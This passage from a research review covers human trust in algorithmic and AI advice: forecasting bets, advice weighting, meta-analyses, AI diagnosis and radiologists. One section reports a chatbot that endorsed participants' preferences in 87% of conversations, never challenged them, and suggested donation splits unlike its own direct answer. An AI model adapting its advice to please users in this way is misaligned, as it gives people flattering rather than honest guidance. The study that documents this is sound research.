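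| What participants had seen | MBA students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model make mistakes cut the share of participants who chose it by more than half in the MBA task and by about a quarter in the airline task, while seeing their own mistakes hardly changed their choices. Yet the model was more accurate than the participants in both tasks, with an average error of 22 percentiles versus 27 in the MBA task and 4.3 ranks versus 8.3 in the airline task.

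Among participants who saw both sets of results, about a third in the MBA task but only a tenth in the airline task had reason to prefer their own forecasts, because they had happened to do as well as the model or better. In both studies, even those who had seen the model beat them chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part earlier. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. They did choose the model more often than people who were choosing between it and their own forecasts.

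### What people learned from the mistakes

The MBA model forecast poorly. If the students' true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 every time would have given an average error of 25 percentiles, only slightly larger than the model's and smaller than the participants'. The payments imply that the model's forecasts were within five percentiles of the true value for about 18% of students, and the participants' for about 14%.

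People who had seen no results were far too optimistic. They thought the model would come within five percentiles of the right answer 47% of the time and that they would do so 37% of the time. Seeing the model err made people's opinion of it more accurate. Those who watched it lowered their estimate to 28%, which was still too high. Their mistake was to remain so optimistic about themselves. Even participants who saw both the model's results and their own thought they came within five percentiles 32% of the time, more than twice the real rate.

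In the airline study, more accurate beliefs did not lead most people to choose the model. People who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were about six and two. People who had seen both the model's results and their own gave lower estimates of 16 and 9. They still expected the model to get nearly twice as many exactly right, yet 58% of them bet on themselves.

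People who had seen the MBA model's results were less confident in it, with an average rating of about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among those who had not. Average confidence in their own forecasts was also about 2.6, whatever they had seen. People who were equally confident in both usually bet on their own forecasts.

The researchers asked about confidence only after participants had placed their bets, so some people may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice. This makes the bets stronger evidence than the ratings.

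### Why a model's errors count for more

In every condition where Dietvorst and colleagues asked, participants thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. One theory had assumed the opposite, that people think a formula is bound to make mistakes while a person might get everything right. Among airline participants who thought the model was more likely to be perfect, seeing its results still reduced the share choosing it from 63% to 55%. The drop across all participants was larger, about 15 points, so beliefs about perfection may explain part of the effect.

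People may also expect too much of machines at the start. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people often assumed algorithms were nearly perfect, then quickly lost trust after even a minor error. The airline model result fits this account, since people expected the model to get 24 more states right than it did.

Another possibility is that people expect to improve and think a formula can't. Participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In one of the MBA studies, all 206 participants made forecasts for 15 students with feedback and then for ten more. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles on the first set and 28.6 on the second, while the model's was about 22.6 on both. Longer practice might have helped, but their confidence that they would improve was misplaced for the ten forecasts they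 were betting on.

According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, his later work suggests that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it does better than they would. In one study, participants who learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with their own forecasts, even though they believed it would beat them. This would explain why people who were equally confident in the algorithm and the human chose the human.

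### Hoping for a perfect forecast

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that each additional unit of error matters less to people than the one before, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by two feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by ten and by twelve. They tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants.

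Someone who feels this way may prefer a worse forecaster. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 5, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 12 the other half. The person's average error is 6. But if each error feels only as bad as its square root, the algorithm's errors feel like 2.2 and the person's feel like 1.7 on average, so the person seems better.

Chicago Booth describes experiments in which people chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was more likely to be far off. In other experiments, the researchers varied how predictable the outcomes were. When outcomes were less predictable, every forecaster had a lower chance of a perfect forecast, including the algorithm. People then became more likely to rely on their own forecasts instead of the algorithm's, even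 though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy.

Preferring the riskier forecaster can be sensible when a near miss is worth nothing, but only if that forecaster is exactly right more often. In the 2015 airline task, people were exactly right on 4% of states and the model on 12%. Those participants also believed the model was more likely to be exactly right, so a preference for risk can't by itself explain why they rejected it.

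### Letting people adjust the model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues looked for a remedy. Participants forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. The researchers told them a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then let them choose between those forecasts and their own.

Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. The participants who could not change the forecasts had been told a number describing the model's errors but had not seen it make any. In the 2015 MBA study, 65% of the control group chose a model whose error they did not know. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that a number describing a model's errors can put people off about as much as seeing them.

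A second study, with 816 online participants, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Largest adjustment allowed (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.0 |

A two-percentile change can hardly correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have wanted some say in the forecast more than the power to correct it. The limit also meant that bad adjustments could raise the average error by at most two percentiles. In both studies, people made smaller errors when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it.

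In a third study, participants chose a forecasting method after a first round with feedback. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles were then off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who left the forecasts alone by 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who adjusted the forecasts as much as they liked were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts by 24.5. Because people picked their own method, more careful forecasters may have favoured some methods over others. Still, the benefit came from using the model, and adjusting its forecasts did little or no good.

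People can choose a model more often without forecasting better. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* includes a version of the airline task in which some participants could change the model's forecasts for ten of 20 states by any amount. Of these participants, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could not change it. Their forecasts were no more accurate, partly because their changes were so large.

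People want control over other people's forecasts as well as those of machines. When people could adjust another person's forecasts by up to five percentiles, the share willing to use them rose from 21% to 41%. For an algorithm with the same stated error, the share rose from 46% to 69%. People were therefore more willing to use the algorithm than another person's forecasts, whether or not they could adjust them, which is closer to algorithm appreciation than to aversion.

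Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found that letting users select the algorithm that trains the model reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change its input factors did not. Giving users control over both the training and the output worked no better than giving them control over either alone. Gubaydullina, Judek and Lorenz, in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, also found that letting people influence the input reduced aversion less than letting them make limited changes to the output.

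Chess and Go players have a similar small say when they choose among moves that an engine rates almost equally.

### Repeated feedback and later tests

The 2015 result has held up in some settings but not all. Similar earlier studies had given weaker results, so Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline study to replicate a smaller one, and it confirmed the effect.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found in *Watch Me Improve* that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. People relied less on the algorithm than on the human only after becoming familiar with an adviser that made mistakes, and this difference disappeared when they saw that the algorithm could learn. This supports the idea that people hold an algorithm's errors against it partly because they expect it to repeat them.

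In Leffrang, Bösch and Müller's *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), participants managed flood defences for ten rounds. In each round they forecast a river's water level, saw advice, revised their forecast and learned the true level. They all received the same advice, but half were told it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a human expert. The advice was good in every round except the first, when it was so bad that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money.

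The bad start did not turn people against the algorithm more than against the expert. Over the experiment, the weight of advice averaged 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert, and reliance on the algorithm grew more over time. With only 87 participants in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate aversion in the first rounds. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, so participants could tell that the bad forecast was unusual. The MBA participants had no such record, and the large errors they saw were typical of their model. Together, the two experiments seem to give good evidence that people lose confidence after a series of typical errors, but not that one exceptional error has the same effect.

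How people judge an algorithm's errors also depends on what they regard as normal. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told participants about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a scale from 1 to 6.

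| Usual method at the college | Error by the algorithm | Error by the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 |

People judged the same error more harshly when an algorithm made it, but the gap was less than half as large where algorithms were the usual method. The gap shrank mainly because people judged the human officer more harshly, while their opinions of the algorithm barely improved. Some chess spectators similarly condemn a grandmaster's move as soon as the engine's evaluation drops. However, the participants were judging an invented case and had no money at stake.

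Some people who seem averse to an algorithm may just be confident in their first answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 44.4% of the time, and members of the public 45.1%. The study counts these cases as algorithm aversion but acknowledges that people may have kept their answers because they felt sure of them, without distrusting the algorithm.

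### From ordinary models to superhuman ones

None of the models in the 2015 experiments was superhuman. They beat students and online workers who had never done the task before, and at most they halved the participants' error. Dietvorst and colleagues presume that people would keep using an algorithm with a large enough advantage in accuracy even after seeing it err, but they did not test one that was many times more accurate than people.

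The experiments also made errors unmistakable by showing the true percentile next to the forecast. A Go professional who thinks an engine has made a mistake usually has only her own judgment to go by, and the mistake may be hers. In the earlier worked example, the expert and the machine disagree on 32% of questions, although the machine is wrong on only 5%. An expert who assumes the machine is wrong whenever they disagree will therefore think it errs more than six times as often as it does. If she reacts to these apparent errors as the participants reacted to real ones, she will lose confidence in the machine largely because of answers that were correct.

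On the other hand, she may never see a confirmed error, and seeing errors is what made the participants lose confidence. If she knows the superhuman machine's record, her trust in it could be more stable than these experiments suggest.

Experts also have more to lose than laboratory participants. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger in people whose forecasts it threatens to replace. They cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse.

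The experiments on unpredictable outcomes probably come closest to the superhuman case. The algorithm used the best possible strategy, so no human expert could have beaten it on average, but it still made visible errors. People were most likely to reject it when the outcomes were hardest to predict, and some did so even though they believed it was better than they were. When chance plays a large part in the outcome, a machine can be far better than any expert and still often be wrong, so someone who compares its forecasts with perfection rather than with human forecasts will find reasons to reject it however good it becomes.

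## Advice experiments: when people prefer the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often give its advice more weight than a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested this preference in *Algorithm appreciation* by giving all participants the same advice and changing only its stated source.

In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Half read that 163 was the average guess of people in an earlier study. The other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm only averaged 415 people's guesses.

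Other participants predicted where pop songs would rank on the next week's chart, or how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| Task | Advice said to come from people | Advice said to come from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
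| Photograph again, with one person as the human adviser | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People preferred the algorithm's advice even in matchmaking. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgment, to predict the matchmaking result. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice. In the repeat of the photograph task, 39 of the 52 participants who could choose their adviser chose the algorithm.

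Participants still used the algorithm much less than they should have. In a further experiment with 671 people, some read that the advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and others read that it came from an algorithm using the estimates of all 314. The right weight is about 0.5 for a single person's guess and close to 1 for an average of 314 guesses. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34. They preferred the algorithm, but fell further short of the right weight with it.

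### How this fits with algorithm aversion

These results agree with those of Dietvorst and colleagues where the experiments' conditions overlap. Most of Dietvorst's participants bet on their own forecasts after seeing a model err, but most people in the control groups, who had seen no errors, chose the model. Logg's participants had seen no errors either. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have often cited Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, which it never claimed.

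Whether people choose the algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task, without showing participants any results, and asked 403 people whose forecast should determine their pay. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. People were about equally confident in the model in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger, so some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is confidence in oneself.

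Even the 66% may overstate how readily people defer to a machine. These participants chose before they had seen any facts about the state or made a forecast. They therefore had no opinion of their own for the model's forecast to contradict, unlike a Go professional looking at an engine's strange move.

The measures also differ in that weight of advice lets a person accept part of the advice, while a bet on one forecaster is all or nothing. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation, but her final estimate is still closer to her own first estimate than to the algorithm's. If she had to bet on one of those two, she might well choose her own, and the experiment would count her as algorithm averse.

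### The national-security professionals

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government. Everyone guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The advice on the three forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament, and the researchers again attributed it either to people or to an algorithm.

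Online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human forecasters'. The professionals gave little weight to either, so their discounting of the algorithm is not algorithm aversion.

It seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was attributed to people, but the online participants did better when it was attributed to an algorithm, because they moved further towards the advice. The paper's conclusion that algorithmic advice "falls on deaf expert ears" is now one of its best-known findings.

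The evidence that ignoring the advice made forecasts less accurate is thin, because it rests on only three events. Logg and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared error, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The tournament's forecast for the Tesla event, which did not happen, was 20% and scored 0.08. Its forecast for Britain's step was 54% and scored 0.42. Its forecast for the sanctions was only 12%, but they came two days before the deadline, so it scored 1.55. The average is 0.68, while someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.50. With three different events, ignoring the advice might have improved accuracy.

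The evidence that professionals take less advice is stronger than the evidence that they did worse as a result. But the two groups differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men.

### Advice far from one's own view

None of Logg's experiments was designed to vary how much the advice surprised people. Yaniv did this in a second study, in which 48 people dated historical events. For each question, a computer searched 120 earlier participants' answers and picked one as advice that was either near the person's own answer, at an intermediate distance from it or far from it. The average distances were 24, 50 and 94 years. Yaniv split the participants in half by the accuracy of their first answers.

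| Participants | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Only the more knowledgeable half of the students discounted advice more heavily as it became more surprising. This was reasonable because their first answers were off by 35 years on average, so a fellow student who disagreed by 94 years was usually the one who was wrong. The advice cut their error by 6%, compared with 27% in the other half.

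People's sense of what is plausible also carries some information. In a third study, Yaniv had a computer generate advice by adding a fixed number of years to each person's answer or subtracting it, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Without being told which was which, the more knowledgeable half of the participants gave advice far from their own answers a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away.

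*Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is* (Ravazzolo and Røisland, 2010) shows mathematically that discounting distant advice can be rational for someone who knows her own competence better than her adviser's. Suppose a historian's errors in dating documents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. Her adviser is equally likely to be good, with a standard deviation of 5 years, or bad, with one of 40. If she knows the adviser is good, she should give the advice a weight of 0.8 however far it is from her own date. If she doesn't know, the distance is evidence about the adviser's quality. Advice 5 years away probably comes from a good adviser and should get a weight of 0.63. The right weight falls to 0.40 at 20 years and 0.07 at 40 years, because a good adviser's date would almost never be 40 years from hers.

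A long track record removes most of this uncertainty, and with it most of the reason to discount surprising advice. Some reason remains if the machine occasionally fails badly. Suppose 95% of a machine's dates are of the good kind and 5% of the bad kind. Advice 20 years from the historian's own estimate should then get a weight of 0.76, nearly as much as if the machine never failed. At 40 years, the right weight drops to 0.18. The historian should accept quite surprising answers from such a machine but still check those that seem absurd.

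Later work suggests that people discount surprising advice less than Yaniv's results imply. In six experiments by Schultze and colleagues, students estimated quantities such as the distance between two capitals or the calories in a food, then saw advice that differed from their estimate by 5% to 150%. In the curve fitted to all six experiments, the weight students gave the advice rises from about 0.17 when it was 5% away to a peak of about 0.33 at 64%, then falls only to about 0.28 at 150%. The decline beyond the peak was statistically significant in only three of the experiments.

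People moved a similar share of the way towards advice whether it was near their own estimate or far from it, so the most surprising advice changed their estimates the most. Someone who moves 28% of the way towards advice that differs from her estimate by 150% changes her estimate by 42%. But in the largest experiment, participants completely ignored even distant advice in 30–40% of cases, so when they did respond to it, they moved much further than the average.

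In Logg's photograph experiment, everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, so how surprising it was depended on their first guesses. Those guesses did not predict how much weight people gave the advice. This is weak evidence that the distance between guess and advice made no difference, since the effects of guesses far above and far below 163 could have cancelled each other out.

### Judging a machine by how often it agrees

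People who never learn whether a model's predictions were right have little except their own opinions to judge it by. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested how people judge a model in this situation. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their own, but they never learned which predictions were correct.

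The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently, with at least 80% giving the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of them. Lu and Yin set up three models so that each was also right on exactly 14, but they agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases. Each worker saw predictions from one model. On ten further cases, all three models made identical predictions.

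Workers who had seen the most agreement were more likely than those who had seen the least to switch to the model's answer on the later cases, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models had done equally well.

Judging a model by agreement underrates a model that is better than its user. The majority was wrong on six of the 20 cases, so a model that got all 20 right would have agreed with the majority on only 14. Anyone who went by agreement would have rated it below the model that agreed every time and got those six wrong.

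More generally, suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability h and a machine with probability m, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

In the earlier worked example, where the expert is right 70% of the time and the machine 95%, they agree on 68% of questions. No independent machine can agree with her more often than she is right, so even a perfect one would agree with her on only 70%. A copy of her would agree with her on every question.

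She could use the formula to calculate the machine's accuracy from how often they agree, but only if she knew her own accuracy. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, a 68% agreement rate implies that the machine is right 72.5% of the time. She will conclude that it is clearly worse than she is, when it is much better. The method works well for people who are almost always right when they feel sure, but they have little to learn from a machine on the questions they feel sure about.

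In a second experiment, with 466 workers, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Workers then relied more on the model if it was the accurate one, and how often it had agreed with them earlier had no clear effect. They relied slightly more on an accurate model that had often disagreed with them than on one that had usually agreed, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these workers had begun to doubt themselves.

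A third experiment varied how sure people felt. When people disagreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less, but only if the cases they agreed on were also mostly ones they felt sure about. If they had agreed mostly on cases they found hard, disagreeing on cases they felt sure about made no clear difference. Lu and Yin see a risk of overreliance, because people who doubt their own ability may overlook a valid warning.

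### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses combine many such studies by converting each result to a common scale, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. In Logg's photograph experiment, the algorithm label raised the average weight by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was 0.42. Below, a positive d means people preferred the machine and a negative d means they preferred the human.

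Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research with 76,142 participants. The average effect size (d) was −0.21, a small preference for humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging an AI would be more favourable than a random person judging a human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

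Xin Qin and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) divides the evidence by task instead of relying on one average. The paper covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a summary from MIT Sloan, a co-author's business school. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than people at each task and whether the task called for attention to the individual. The table gives the average d for each combination, from a version of the analysis that excludes eight extreme results.

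| | Individual attention matters little | Individual attention matters |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People preferred the machine only when it seemed more capable and the task was impersonal, such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. According to MIT Sloan, AI is at least as good as people at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients are reluctant to rely on it because they want a diagnosis tailored to them.

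The two reviews are compatible. The plain average of the four figures in the table is −0.25, close to Zehnle's overall result, so a mildly negative average can include a group of tasks where people favour machines. Results vary widely even within that group. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* predicts that 80% of new studies in it will fall between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes slight aversion.

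It is not very surprising that people prefer a machine they think is better at an impersonal task. The finding matters for superhuman advice because the preference depends on how capable people think the machine is. People can still be averse to a machine that outperforms every expert if they haven't heard about its record or don't believe it. The review also combines attitudes with behaviour, so its averages reflect trust as well as reliance.

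Attitudes toward AI may be changing. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses became less negative over the years, especially judgments of AI's competence, and that aversion was close to zero in the most recent studies. They also found stronger aversion to robots than to algorithms, and smaller effects in more realistic experiments. The trend over time could reflect changes in what researchers chose to test, so it does not prove that people changed their minds. The studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to the chatbots they now consult every day.

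### Advice from language models

Newer experiments present the adviser as the kind of AI assistant that people use at work or at home. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a game in which they made forecasts for a city government. In some rounds they saw two recommendations, one attributed to an organisation's AI system and the other to a personal AI assistant. They gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first forecast and divided the rest between the two recommendations. Logg's participants had usually given more than half to their own, but they had only one adviser, so the comparison doesn't show that people now defer to AI more. When getting the personal assistant's advice took an extra step, some players never asked for it.

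In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they had, and promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to one, but the main results were the same among those who believed it.

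Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), and as more rational and more convincing. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The amount people had in mind before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave.

The advice gave people little reason to change their minds, which may be why they seemed to trust it without relying on it. Maier and colleagues found that the chatbot endorsed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. When they put the decision to the chatbot directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the splits it suggested averaged £36.70 for charity, almost the same as the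 human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the chatbot had adapted to its users.

People who judge advisers by agreement will favor a chatbot that adapts in this way, but its agreement is almost no evidence of whether they are right. Participants also thought that advisers who agreed with them, human or AI, were less manipulative. This doesn't show whether they would have followed the chatbot if it had told them to give away all £97, and a donation has no correct answer to judge their choice against.

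Some people give AI considerable authority without any evidence of its accuracy. Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first held $1, and the second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take it alone, or nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. Taking only the second makes sense only if you treat your own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational.

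In the first two studies, 41–45% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15–26% when a random device had filled the box. There was no real prediction, and nobody had told participants that the AI was accurate. In hypothetical versions of the choice, such as one about a job interview, 37% gave up the sure gain when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

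Naito and Shirado also had some participants play five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. Anyone who took one box saw that the AI was wrong and won nothing. The share taking one box fell over the rounds, much as confidence in Dietvorst's models fell among people who saw them err. In the last round, 31% still took one box, twice the share in the earlier study's random groups.

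## Medicine: doctors who override a more accurate machine

Most of the people in these experiments had little expertise and little to lose. Doctors have years of training and are responsible for patients, and the machines that advise them are now more accurate than they are at some diagnostic tasks.

In October 2026, Microsoft reported on MAI-DxO, its diagnostic system built on language models, in *Science* and in an announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

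*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint of the same work, describes how the cases were simulated. A physician or program reads a few lines about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case answers each request, and makes up a plausible result for any test the published case doesn't mention. MAI-DxO uses its own language model to play a panel of doctors, one of whom keeps track of the possible diagnoses while another argues against the leading one.

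One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. A language model used without the panel identified the antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the simulated patient admitted drinking it.

### What the simulation leaves out

Every patient in the hard cases was seriously ill, so the preprint could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. That rate matters a great deal in an ordinary clinic. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and a system detects it 80% of the time but also suggests it for 2% of everyone else. It would suggest the disease for about 21 of every 1,000 patients, and on average fewer than one of them would have it, so a doctor who dismissed the suggestion as far-fetched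 would usually be right.

The physicians were also working outside their normal conditions. All 21 in the preprint's version were generalists, and the best of them solved only 41% of the cases. In practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The 2026 results don't include teams of specialists either, so they show that MAI-DxO is better than individual generalists at this task, but not that it is better than the best doctors for each disease. They also don't show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

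Some evidence comes from real patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of patients already treated in the emergency department. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case it correctly linked the illness to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

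All these studies compare machines with doctors who work without them, so they don't show what a doctor does when the machine's diagnosis differs from her own.

### 227 radiologists and an X-ray program

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They first released the results in 2023. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had certain conditions. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI program's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. Many judged the same patients with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, they did so at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

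The program had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition without access to clinical histories. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it, although it was not superhuman. The standard would underrate a superhuman program, because it would count as errors any findings the program correctly detected but the specialists had missed.

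Seeing the program's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and slowed them down by about 4%. The radiologists did use the predictions, moving their own probabilities 18% closer to the program's. The predictions improved accuracy when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced it when the program was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. These effects roughly cancelled out, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions than without them.

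Most participants trusted the program but did not know how to combine its reading with their own, so distrust does not seem to be the explanation. Before starting, they had read about the program's performance and seen fifty examples of its output. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice.

### Two errors in combining the readings

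Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists changed their minds with a formula for the log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the probability of its prediction if the patient has the condition divided by the probability if she does not. Someone who combined this evidence correctly with their own would have b = 1 and d = 1. In the version that fits the radiologists best, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

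Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is eight times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without it. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, the odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, they rise to about 1 to 2, or 34%.

If this had been their only error, the AI would still have helped, though less than it could have. A radiologist who adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, does no worse than if she hadn't adjusted it. But the radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

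This can lead someone to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI says 30%. She has already counted the shadow, so if the AI normally gives 60% when a shadow this clear turns out to be the disease, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. With the estimated weights, a radiologist who overlooked this and compared the 30% only with the usual 15% would raise her estimate to 56%.

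Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probability estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them. In cases where treating their own reading and the AI's as independent moved the estimate in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' average error by about four percentage points.

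The radiologists underweighted the AI's advice much as experts discount advice in laboratory studies, but their underweighting is harder to correct. Telling them to give the AI more weight would not be enough, and could do harm, unless they also learned how much of its evidence they had already seen.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Other radiologists have made errors by following a machine's advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the fictitious product a good track record. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly. The last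 column combines these figures for a set of 40 mammograms with 12 wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
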